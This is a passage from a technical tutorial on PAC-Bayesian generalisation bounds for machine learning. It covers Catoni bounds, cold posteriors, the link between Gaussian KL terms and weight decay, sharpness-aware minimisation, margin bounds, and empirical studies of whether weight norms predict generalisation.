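The simplest remedy is to give prior weight only to hypotheses whose losses stay between two limits a and b. For example, a classifier that never gives any class a probability below 0.01 has a log loss of at most 4.6. Catoni's 2003 bound is still useless at λ = n, because its Hoeffding term, λ(b − a)²/(8n), is then 2.65 nats in this example, however large the sample. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a log loss of only 2.30. (Germain and colleagues use a looser constant, which makes the term (b − a)²/2 at λ = n.) Catoni's 2007 form has the same minimiser and gives a tighter bound. With a training loss of 0.1 and unlimited data, it gives 0.44, which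 is still well above the true loss.

Choosing λ = √n makes the Hoeffding term vanish as n grows, but it also gives the data less weight in the Gibbs posterior than Bayes' rule does. With 10,000 examples, the Gibbs posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/100, so it moves only as far from the prior as a Bayesian posterior would after 100 examples with the same average losses. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) finds the λ = n bound interesting because of its connection to Bayes' rule, even though the bound does not converge.

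Regression needs weaker conditions, because a Gaussian likelihood makes the log loss a squared error. The sub-Gaussian form of Catoni's 2003 bound has a constant of σ²/2 at λ = n. Germain and colleagues also prove a version for sub-gamma losses, which can take large values more often than sub-Gaussian losses, roughly as often as a gamma distribution does. The constant is then σ²/(2(1 − c)), where the scale parameter c must be below 1. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian prior on the weights, they show that c must be at least twice the input variance times the prior variance, so with inputs of variance 1 the prior variance must be under 1/2. In all these cases the constant can make the certificate useless, but it is the same for every Q and so doesn't affect which Q the learner chooses.

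### Evidence lower bound, message length and PAC-Bayes bound

Bayesian machine learning usually states the λ = n objective with its sign reversed, as the evidence lower bound:

(average log-likelihood under Q) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln G.

"Evidence" is another name for the marginal likelihood. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from Q to the Bayesian posterior. Variational inference maximises the left-hand side over a restricted family of distributions Q.

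The same quantity is the length of a message that sends the labels to a receiver when both sender and receiver know the inputs and the prior. Given a hypothesis, the length needed to send the labels is their log loss. Sending a hypothesis drawn from Q adds KL(Q‖P), once the sender recovers the spare bits that Wilson describes. In the coin example the message takes 5.56 nats, or 8.0 bits, compared with 10 bits for sending the tosses one by one.

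Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, treat maximising the evidence lower bound as ordinary regularised training over distributions instead of single predictors. Following Jeremias Knoblauch and colleagues, they argue that if the prior or likelihood may be wrong, we can replace the KL divergence with any other measure of dissimilarity that is zero only when Q = P, and they use the Wasserstein distance. This is a coherent way to train, but the guarantee that came with the KL divergence no longer applies, and the new penalty needs a separate proof.

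In the evidence lower bound and the message length, one nat of KL divergence always counts as much as one nat of log loss. In the PAC-Bayesian bounds without a λ, this trade-off varies because the KL term sits under a square root or inside an inverse binary kl. In the earlier example, with 60,000 training examples, a training error of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, an extra nat must remove 1/(4 × allowance) training mistakes to leave the square-root bound unchanged. For the binary-kl bound, the number of mistakes is 1 divided by the difference between the log-odds of the bound and the log-odds of the training error.

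| KL (nats) | Square-root bound | Mistakes per nat | Binary-kl bound | Mistakes per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 8.3 | 0.030 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.224 | 1.2 | 0.134 | 0.49 |
| 20,000 | 0.428 | 0.61 | 0.342 | 0.31 |

Regularisation therefore weakens as Q moves away from the prior. Near the prior, an extra nat of KL divergence must remove several mistakes to lower the bound, while at 20,000 nats removing less than one is enough. In every row of the table, the square-root form penalises the KL divergence more heavily than the binary-kl form does, so training on this looser bound also gives a Q closer to the prior.

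The changing price complicates optimisation. One can write the square-root bound as a minimum over λ and alternate between updating Q and updating λ, but Alquier warns that this can end in a local minimum. He recommends a 2017 bound by Niklas Thiemann and colleagues, which holds for all γ between 0 and 2 at once:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − γ/2) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( nγ(1 − γ/2) ).

For a given γ, the Gibbs posterior with λ = γn minimises the bound. At γ = 1 the right-hand side is 2(training error + KL term/n), so the two terms have the same relative weight as in Bayesian inference. In the 5,000-nat example the best γ is 0.90, which gives a bound of 0.205, between the square-root and binary-kl values.

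### Tempering and cold posteriors

Bayes' rule fixes λ at n. Practitioners often get better results with another value, described by a temperature T = n/λ. A tempered posterior is proportional to P(h) × likelihood^(1/T), which is the Gibbs posterior for log loss. A cold posterior, in the strict sense, also raises the prior to the power 1/T, with T below 1. For a Gaussian prior, raising it to this power only multiplies its variance by T. Zhang (2024) points out in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that Bayesian inference, tempering and many PAC-Bayesian objectives are the same optimisation problem with different values of T.

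T = 1 has no special status in PAC-Bayesian theory. In Bayesian inference, it should be the best choice if the prior and likelihood are correct and the computation is exact. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks often predict better at T < 1, and researchers have disputed the cause since.

Wenzel's group suspected that the prior causes the cold posterior effect, because most Bayesian networks give every weight an independent Gaussian prior, which may put most of its probability on implausible functions. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues supported this in 2022, when they sampled from the posterior and found that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the effect. Laurence Aitchison and others blame the likelihood instead, because curators filter and clean image datasets, which makes the labels less noisy than the standard likelihood assumes.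 Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, may also distort the likelihood. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect in their experiments to augmentation, but Seth Nabarro and colleagues still found an effect after treating augmentation in a principled way. *Priors Matter*, a 2025 paper on Bayesian deep Q-learning, examines the question in reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with little data and needs good uncertainty estimates as well as good predictions.

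Zhang argues that a cold posterior effect implies underfitting. Cooling a tempered posterior always lowers its average training loss, so if cooling the Bayesian posterior also lowers the loss on new data, some other distribution beats the Bayesian posterior on both. A wrong prior or likelihood that causes overfitting will therefore not produce a cold posterior effect. Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is itself a Bayesian posterior for another model. In regression with Gaussian noise, T = 0.5 is the same as halving the assumed noise variance. In classification, likelihood^(1/T) no longer sums to 1 over the classes, and the factor that corrects this amounts to a change of prior. An experiment that varies only T therefore can't separate a bad prior from a bad likelihood.

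One way to avoid this problem is to study a model that is correct by construction. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) used linear regression with the true prior and noise level, and still found a cold posterior effect. The cause is the mean-field approximation, which treats all weights as independent. Take two weights with prior variance 1 and inputs whose two coordinates are always equal, and suppose the data reduce the exact posterior variance along the direction of the inputs to 0.01. The best mean-field Gaussian has a variance of 0.0198 in that direction, about twice as much. With 1,024 weights and the same exact variance, it has a variance of 0.91, close to the prior variance of 1. Cooling multiplies the variance by T without changing the mean, so a T of about 0.5 corrects the variance in the first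 case and a T of about 0.011 in the second.

The repair works only for inputs like the training data. In the two-weight case, for inputs at right angles to the training data, the exact variance is still 1 but the approximation gives 0.0198, so correcting this would need T of about 50. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on standard regression datasets, where the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. A network of width 512 gave much wider uncertainty bands than one of width 16 on the same data.

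Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the idea on image classifiers without data augmentation. They combined four priors with seven approximation methods and cooled the posterior from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷. The cold posterior effect varied little with the prior but a lot with the method. It was pronounced for mean-field methods and weak for methods that train several interacting networks. This is evidence against the prior being the main cause when the approximation is crude. The prior could still be the main cause in other settings, because all four priors were simple distributions over individual weights with fixed settings, and Fortuin's earlier result came from a more accurate method. The experiment also didn't vary the likelihood.

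A PAC-Bayesian certificate remains valid if one tries any number of temperatures on the same training data and keeps the posterior with the smallest binary-kl bound on the error rate. The prior in the KL term must stay the same throughout, even if the cooled posterior was derived from a sharpened prior.

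## Why a squared weight norm can replace the KL term

If the prior and posterior are both Gaussian distributions over a model's weights, the KL term becomes a squared distance between two weight vectors. Penalising it is then much like weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero during training. The match is exact only under certain conditions, most of which concern the noise that the posterior adds to the weights.

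### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

Write the d weights of a network as one long vector. Let the prior P be a Gaussian centred at a vector w₀, with independent noise of variance σ² on every weight, and let Q be the same Gaussian moved to the learned weights w. Drawing a hypothesis from Q then means adding fresh noise of standard deviation σ to each learned weight. Because the variances are equal, the normalising constants cancel, and the log density ratio at a weight vector v is

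ln( Q(v)/P(v) ) = ( ‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖² ) / (2σ²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The KL divergence is the average of this quantity under Q. The average of ‖v − w‖² is dσ², the total variance of the noise. The average of ‖v − w₀‖² is ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ², because noise with mean zero adds its variance to the squared distance. The two noise terms cancel, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

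For a given σ and distance moved, the KL term does not depend on the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights has the same KL term as one with a thousand. The noise level σ has a large effect. If the squared distance is 100, the KL term is 1,250 nats at σ = 0.2, 5,000 at σ = 0.1 and 20,000 at σ = 0.05.

Now let Q have its own variance s², while the prior keeps σ². The same calculation gives

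KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) × [ s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²) ].

The first term comes from moving the centre, and the only variance in it is the prior's. The bracket comes from changing the width. Its s²/σ² part grows as Q becomes wider than the prior, its logarithm grows as Q becomes narrower, and the −1 makes the bracket zero when the widths are equal. As s shrinks to zero, the logarithm goes to infinity because the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite when Q is concentrated on a single point.

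When Q and the prior have different standard deviations, the KL term again grows with the number of weights. If Q has half the prior's standard deviation, the mismatch adds 0.32 nats per weight, or 318,000 nats for a million weights. Even a standard deviation of 0.9σ adds about 10,000 nats, twice as much as moving the centre adds in the example with σ = 0.1.

Q can also have a different noise level for each weight, in which case the bracket becomes a sum over weights. Hadiji (2024), in *Theoretical Principles of Deep Learning*, uses this version to explain why the bounds can work for trained networks. If training ends in a wide minimum, where the loss barely changes as the weights move, Q can keep its noise levels close to the prior's without harming the predictions. Another option is to use fewer noisy weights. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each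 weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and put the noise on those. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10, this replaces a million noisy weights with 20,000, and the complexity term in their bound shrinks by a factor of about seven.

### Noise level and sharpness

A large σ makes the KL term small, but the bound also contains r(Q), the average training error of the noisy network. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, split that average into two parts:

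r(Q) = r(w) + [ average of r(w + noise) − r(w) ].

They call the part in brackets the expected sharpness, which is how much noise in the weights raises the training loss on average. Raising σ lowers the KL term and usually raises the sharpness. The next table uses 60,000 examples, a squared distance of 100 and δ = 0.05. Its training errors are invented to show the typical pattern.

| σ | KL (nats) | Training error with noise | Binary-kl bound |
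|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.134 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.15 | 0.232 |

For a smooth loss the best compromise has a simple form. Near a minimum, noise raises the loss by about σ²T/2, where T is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Write D for the squared distance ‖w − w₀‖². The objective J(Q) from Catoni's 2003 bound is then about

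r(w) + σ²T/2 + D/(2σ²λ),

and σ² = √(D/(λT)) minimises it, with the value r(w) + √(DT/λ). The penalty that remains is the square root of distance times curvature. A network that travelled far can still have a good bound if its minimum is flat, and a sharp minimum does little harm close to w₀.

Since σ is also the prior's standard deviation, the analyst can't insert the best value afterwards. As with λ, the analyst has to list candidates in advance and split δ among them. With the three values in the table, each prior gets δ/3, which adds ln 3 = 1.1 nats to the KL term and raises the best bound by about 0.00002. The list can also be infinite, for example if the j-th value gets 6δ/(π²j²), because these shares add up to δ. Choosing the hundredth value then adds 9.7 nats to the KL term.

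Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, apply this device to the formula with unequal variances. For a given s, the best prior variance is σ² = s² + D/d, and substituting it gives

KL(Q‖P) = (d/2) × ln( 1 + D/(ds²) ).

Suppose the weights are at squared distance D = 100 from the prior mean and the noise has standard deviation s = 0.1. With the best prior variance, the KL term is 4,975 nats for a million weights, close to D/(2s²) = 5,000, but only 1,199 nats for 1,000 weights. It is close to a squared norm only when the squared distance per weight is small compared with the noise variance. Otherwise it grows roughly logarithmically with D. The prior variance is chosen from a grid so fine that rounding adds at most half a nat. The union bound over the whole grid adds about 30 nats with 60,000 examples and a million weights.

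### From the bound to sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues used this reasoning to motivate a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They centre the prior at zero, so that D = ‖w‖², and then change the bound in three steps. They replace the average over noise with a maximum. Noise of standard deviation σ on d weights almost always has a length close to σ√d, so the average loss under noise is at most the worst loss within a radius ρ slightly above σ√d, plus a small allowance for the rare longer draws. Next, they assume that noise doesn't lower the expected loss on new data, which turns a statement about the noisy network into one about w itself. They expect this to hold at the end of training but not for arbitrary weights. Finally, they replace the square-root term with a constant times ‖w‖², because its exact shape depends heavily on the details of the proof. The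 result is

minimise over w: (largest training loss within distance ρ of w) + constant × ‖w‖².

Each training step computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along it, recomputes the gradient there and uses this second gradient to update the original weights. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Foret and colleagues cut the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent, even though they gave the ordinary training runs twice as many passes through the data.

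The theorem doesn't certify that result. By the calculation in the paper's proof, the bound exceeds 1 whenever ‖w‖² is above ρ²(exp(4n/d) − 1). For a million weights, 50,000 examples and the default ρ of 0.05, that limit is 0.0006, far below the squared norm of any useful network. The limit is so low because the noise is small. A radius of 0.05 spread over a million weights gives a standard deviation of 0.00005 per weight, whereas σ = 0.1 would give a noise vector of length 100.

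The practice also departs from the theory by using uphill steps, whereas the PAC-Bayesian bound is about random noise. In one CIFAR-10 test, uphill steps worked better than random noise of a fixed length. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They found that flatness provably implies good generalisation in some settings, but that in others some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Even then, methods that minimise sharpness still find solutions that generalise well, so flatness alone can't explain why SAM helps.

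### When weight decay is a KL penalty

Take J(Q) = r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ, centre the prior at zero and hold both s and σ fixed. The width term is then a constant, and the learner has to minimise

(average of r(w + noise)) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²λ).

Weight decay is exactly a KL penalty when the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance for every weight, Q adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights, and training minimises the loss averaged over that noise. The equivalence also depends on the optimiser, because shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each step is the same as descending on the squared norm under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately.

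Ordinary training does not meet the condition about noise. It minimises r(w), the loss at a single weight vector, and so leaves out the expected sharpness. It keeps the penalty on ‖w‖² but lacks the distribution over weights that would justify it. Textbooks often give weight decay another Bayesian interpretation, in which the trained network is the most probable weight vector given the data and a Gaussian prior. The logarithm of the prior density gives the same penalty, but the result is still a single vector, and a point mass on that vector has infinite KL divergence from the prior.

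Foret and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 50,000 images with a weight decay of 0.0005, which in the usual convention means a penalty of 0.00025‖w‖². If λ = n, as in Bayes' rule, this corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Few networks would still perform well with noise of that size added to every weight. Suppose this one does with noise of standard deviation s = 0.01. The width term is then 2.5 nats per weight, or 2.5 million nats for a million weights, which is 50 nats per training image. This constant doesn't affect the optimisation because it doesn't depend on w, but it makes the certificate vacuous.

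### Zero or the initial weights

The prior in the theorem can be centred at any point that doesn't depend on the data, including the random initial weights w₀, which are drawn before training. Suppose a million weights start with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the squared norm of w₀ is about 900, and training then moves them by a squared distance of 100 in a direction unrelated to w₀. The final squared norm is about 1,000. With σ = 0.1, the KL term is 50,000 nats for a prior centred at zero, about 45,000 of which come from the initial weights, and 5,000 nats for a prior centred at w₀. With 60,000 examples and a noisy training error of 0.02, the binary-kl bounds are 0.61 and 0.134 respectively.

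Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) centres the prior at the initial weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, give evidence that stochastic gradient descent keeps the distance from the initial weights small without any explicit penalty, but leave open why and whether this is enough to explain generalisation. Researchers are still developing bounds outside PAC-Bayes that depend explicitly on the initial weights, such as those in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026).

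For a prior centred at w₀, the matching penalty is ‖w − w₀‖², not the ‖w‖² used in weight decay. In the example, halving all the trained weights lowers ‖w‖² from 1,000 to 250 but raises ‖w − w₀‖² from 100 to 250.

### A fixed linear classifier

When a linear classifier is deployed without noise, a large margin can replace the noise. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w has length 1 and each input x has length at most 1. The margin of an example with label y, which is 1 or −1, is y(w·x). It is positive when the prediction is correct.

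*PAC-Bayes & Margins*, by Langford and Shawe-Taylor, uses the prior N(0, I), the Gaussian centred at zero with variance 1 in every direction. The posterior is this prior restricted to weight vectors whose component along w is at least μ. The prior gives that region probability F̄(μ), where F̄ is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, so the KL divergence is ln(1/F̄(μ)), the same formula as for McAllester's chosen subsets. An ordinary Gaussian centred at μw is easier to follow and has about the same KL divergence, μ²/2. At μ = 12 this is 72 nats, compared with 75 for the restricted prior.

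With the ordinary Gaussian, the noisy score on an example is μ(w·x) plus a single normal variable with standard deviation at most 1. If the margin is at least γ, the noisy classifier errs with probability at most F̄(μγ). Choosing μ = 3/γ makes this 0.00135, and the KL term becomes

KL(Q‖P) = 9/(2γ²).

The number of features doesn't appear. The learner may choose μ after seeing the data, because μ belongs to Q and the prior stays the same. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, finds the shortest weight vector that scores every training example at 1 or more. That vector is w/γ, so the KL term is 4.5 times its squared norm. Penalising the squared norm here therefore penalises the KL term, even though training adds no noise.

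The majority vote under this Q is the classifier w itself, so the error of w is at most twice the Gibbs risk of the noisy classifier. With γ = 0.25 and 10,000 examples that all meet the margin, the binary-kl bound on the Gibbs risk is 0.012, so w errs on at most 2.5 per cent of new examples.

Doubling gives a loose bound when many training examples violate the margin, so Langford and Shawe-Taylor give a second argument. A slightly modified, simpler version sets μ = 6/γ and counts a noisy prediction as wrong unless its score is at least 3. A training example with margin γ has a mean score of at least 6, so its noisy score falls below 3 with probability at most 0.00135. If w is wrong on a new example, the mean score there is at most 0, so the noisy score falls below 3 at least 99.8 per cent of the time. The error of w is therefore almost no larger than the noisy classifier's error under the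 stricter count. But μ doubles, so the KL term quadruples to 288 nats.

| Training examples with margin below 0.25 | Twice the Gibbs bound | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 20 per cent | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Langford reports on his project page, *prediction bounds*, that the paper has a small bug, which a later tutorial corrects. McAllester (2003) put the result in an explicit form in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* and found it significantly tighter than earlier margin bounds.

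### A fixed neural network

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, extend the margin argument to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The network has L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, at most N units in each layer and inputs of length at most B. The margin is now the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The proof uses the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries.

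The proof first reduces the problem to noise tolerance. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, noise changes every output score by less than γ/4 on all inputs. Keep only the noise draws that satisfy this. The gap between any two scores then changes by less than γ/2. So if the fixed network errs on a new example, the noisy one has a margin of at most γ/2 there, and if the fixed network has a margin above γ on a training example, the noisy one stays above γ/2. Applying the PAC-Bayes bound to the event "margin at most γ/2" gives

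error of the fixed network ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1) ).

Discarding the bad draws can at most double the KL divergence and add 2 nats, and the constants in the formula allow for this.

Next comes the question of how much noise the network tolerates. If noise adds a matrix Uᵢ to layer i, and ‖Uᵢ‖₂ is at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂/L, then the output changes by at most

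e × B × (product of all ‖Wᵢ‖₂) × (sum of ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂).

Each layer multiplies an incoming disturbance by at most the layer's spectral norm and adds a small disturbance of its own, and the ReLU never enlarges a difference. The factor e comes from bounding (1 + 1/L)ᴸ.

The rest is the Gaussian formula. Rescale the layers so that every spectral norm equals the same value β, which leaves the function unchanged. With probability at least 1/2, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2N ln(4LN)) in every layer, so a σ of about γ/(42 L B βᴸ⁻¹ √(N ln(4LN))) is small enough. Putting this σ into ‖w‖²/(2σ²) gives a KL term of the order of

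B² L² N ln(LN) × (product of ‖Wᵢ‖₂²) × (sum of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂²) / γ².

Because β depends on the data, Neyshabur and colleagues prove the bound for a grid of β values and take a union bound. For ten layers and 60,000 examples, the grid needs about 17 points, so the union bound adds under 3 nats.

The bound holds for a fixed network, but it is far too loose to be useful. For three layers of 1,000 units, with B = 1, γ = 1, every spectral norm equal to 1 and every squared Frobenius norm equal to 100, the permitted σ is 0.00008 and the KL term is 22 billion nats. The bound would need about 360 billion examples to fall below 1. In the linear case, the noise adds a single number to the score, however many features there are, but in a network, a noise matrix can stretch its worst input by an amount that grows with √N, and the proof allows for the worst input at every layer. Peter Bartlett and colleagues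 later used a different method to prove a bound that is always at least as good. Neyshabur and colleagues say that the numerical bounds of Dziugaite and Roy are much tighter than either.

### Doubling one layer and halving the next

The rescaling in that proof can change the squared norm without changing the function the network computes. Doubling a ReLU unit's input doubles its output, so the function stays the same if one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve. Suppose each of the two layers has a squared norm of 50. The rescaling raises their total from 100 to 200 + 12.5 = 212.5. With a prior centred at zero and σ = 0.1, the squared-norm formula then gives 10,625 nats instead of 5,000. Even if the noisy training error stayed at 0.02, the bound would rise from 0.134 to 0.22. With a factor of 10 in place of 2, the KL term is about 250,000 nats and the bound is vacuous.

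Sharpness doesn't make up for the difference in norm. Consider a network with two weights, a and b, whose loss is (ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the squared norm is 2 and the curvature T is 4. At a = 2 and b = 1/2, where ab is still 1, they are 4.25 and 8.5, so both have more than doubled, as has the penalty √(DT/λ). *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves that the same rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

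The KL divergence doesn't have this defect if we rescale P and Q in the same way, because its value then stays the same. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) uses this invariance in its bound. But the analyst fixes P before training and can't rescale it to match the learned weights. Let Q′ be the rescaled Q, with its noise doubled in one layer and halved in the next, so that Q′ and Q produce the same random predictions. If each layer has 10,000 weights, KL(Q′‖P) is 21,875 nats, of which the width terms account for 11,250, while KL(Q‖P) is 5,000 nats. Q′ and Q have the same risk, so the analyst may certify Q′ using the smaller KL.

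*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) searches over all such rescalings for the one with the smallest KL term, using an algorithm that always finds the optimum for standard Gaussian priors. The search needs no union bound because the guarantee holds for every Q at once. Optimising the reduced term often made vacuous bounds non-vacuous. The KL divergence between the distributions over functions can be smaller still, and is never larger, because mapping weights to functions can remove differences between P and Q but not add any.

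Weight decay partly balances the layers' norms by itself. If two layers have squared norms A and B, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α gives a total of α²A + B/α², which is smallest when the rescaled layers have equal norms. Since this rescaling doesn't change the training loss, the penalty pushes the layers towards equal norms. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between penalising a quantity such as ‖w‖² during training and using it to compare networks. The penalty may help one network even if ‖w‖² is a poor guide to which of several networks will generalise, since their layers may have different scales.

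## Whether weight norms predict generalisation

Two different claims connect weight norms with generalisation. The first is that penalising the squared weight norm during training yields networks that do better on new data. The second is that, of two trained networks, the one with the smaller norm generalises better. Cheng and colleagues draw this distinction. They expect a quantity that predicts generalisation across many networks to make a promising penalty, but they do not expect a good penalty to predict generalisation in this way.

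A penalty on the weight norm can improve generalisation even when the norm predicts it poorly, as it does for networks whose layers have different scales. The penalty changes every step of training, so its benefit may come from the path the weights take rather than their final size.

The norm can also predict generalisation when penalising it would not improve generalisation. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses the support vector machine as an example. If the data leave a wide gap between the two classes, the shortest weight vector that meets the margin is short and the risk is low. But the norm is an effect of the data and the training rule, and halving the vector after training changes no prediction, so it leaves the risk unchanged. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019)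 adds two reasons why a penalty is a poor test of a measure. The penalty may make the training loss harder to minimise, or it may add nothing because the optimiser already keeps the measure small.

### Norms and the scale of the outputs

Raw norms are hard to compare because classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, also called log loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower this loss further just by enlarging its outputs. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by eight and changes no predicted class. The norm therefore grows for as long as training continues, and Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that its value mostly reflects when training stopped. They correct for this by dividing the norm by the margin, which grows with the outputs.

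With that correction, norms gave the expected ordering in a first test in 2017. On subsets of CIFAR-10, networks that had fitted random labels had larger norms than networks that had fitted the true labels, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. Sharpness alone was a worse predictor, because among smaller networks those trained on random labels were less sharp. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore plotted expected sharpness against the KL term while varying the noise level. At the same expected sharpness, the networks trained on random labels had higher norms.

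"Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning" reports mixed results for the combination of sharpness and KL term. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, yet wider networks generalised better. The combination fell as the width rose to 128 units, but it could not account for the results beyond that. It did better in the paper's random-label test, but that test is an easy one because the networks it compares differ enormously in how well they generalise.

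### Large-scale comparisons

Jiang and colleagues ran a harder test, using over 40 measures and over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main collection contains 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven choices with three settings each: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They aimed to stop training every network at the same loss, 0.01.

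The score compares networks in groups of three that differ in a single hyperparameter. For each group, Kendall's rank coefficient is 1 if the measure and the generalisation gap put the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0.33 if two of the three pairs agree. Jiang and colleagues average this coefficient over all groups and all seven hyperparameters, because a measure that reflected only network depth would get 0.362 on an ordinary rank correlation over the whole collection but only 0.11 on the average.

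| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.341 |
| Weight norm | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.311 |
| Weight norm ÷ tolerated random noise | 0.360 |
| Weight norm ÷ tolerated worst-case noise | 0.398 |
| Tolerated worst-case noise, proportional to each weight, no norm | 0.516 |
| True gap, blurred by noise of 2 percentage points | 0.487 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root, so rescaling the layers does not change it. The tolerated noise is the largest noise level that keeps the training error at or below 10 per cent. The two measures that divide the weight norm by this level are therefore similar in form to ‖w‖²/(2σ²). If there are no ties, a score of 0.360 means that 68 per cent of pairs are in the right order. Even a ranking by the true gap with a small random error added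 scores only 0.487, so these scores are less poor than they look. But Jiang and colleagues saw no significant difference when they dropped the norm and kept only the tolerated noise.

In the same tables, ordering networks by their weight-decay setting, in the direction that practitioners expect to help, gave a coefficient of 0.735. Ordering them by weight norm, when only the weight-decay setting varied, gave 0.124. The setting mattered to generalisation in these networks, but the resulting norm predicted it poorly.

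A prior centred at the initial weights gives a much smaller KL term than one centred at zero, but that term still grows with the distance from the initial weights, and networks that had moved further tended to generalise better. This was true even among networks trained without weight decay. The coefficient was −0.833 when only dropout varied and −0.718 for the learning rate, which suggests that both can improve generalisation while pushing the weights further. The bound remains valid, but the distance, which is only one part of it, ranks these networks in the wrong order.

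Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory that fails badly under one kind of change can still have a good average. They varied width, depth, learning rate and training-set size on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. They judged each measure by its worst case, and every measure got the direction of the change wrong every time under some intervention. This standard is severe, and their breakdown by type of change is more informative. Most measures did reasonably well when training-set size changed, norm-based ones did best on changes in learning rate, and all had trouble with changes in width and depth.

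Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, later found that weight norms can fail to predict generalisation under much smaller changes to training. They trained ResNet-50 on up to 50,000 images of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not fall steadily. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the norm back to between 100,000 and a million, from where it fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was nearly the same in all three versions.

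The combined norm-and-noise measure (0.360 in the table) was much steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, the clothing images and CIFAR-10, whose errors differ widely. The bound in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) put the datasets in the right order. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, so it depends on functions rather than weight vectors. It cannot reflect the choice of optimiser, because the calculation does not include it.

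### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

All these studies reduce each network to one number. Cheng and colleagues suspected that this loses information, and in June 2026 they compared networks on sharpness and complexity separately, using all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are based on the rise in training loss when every weight is perturbed in proportion to its size, either on average or in the worst direction. Each has one version for vanishingly small perturbations and another for a finite perturbation scale of 0.5, which in the average version means noise with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size. The complexity measures are the weight norm, the path norm, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and a "function norm" computed from the network's outputs.

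The prediction is that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another has the smaller generalisation gap. If one network is lower on sharpness and the other on complexity, there is no prediction. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of predictions that turn out wrong. Take four invented networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
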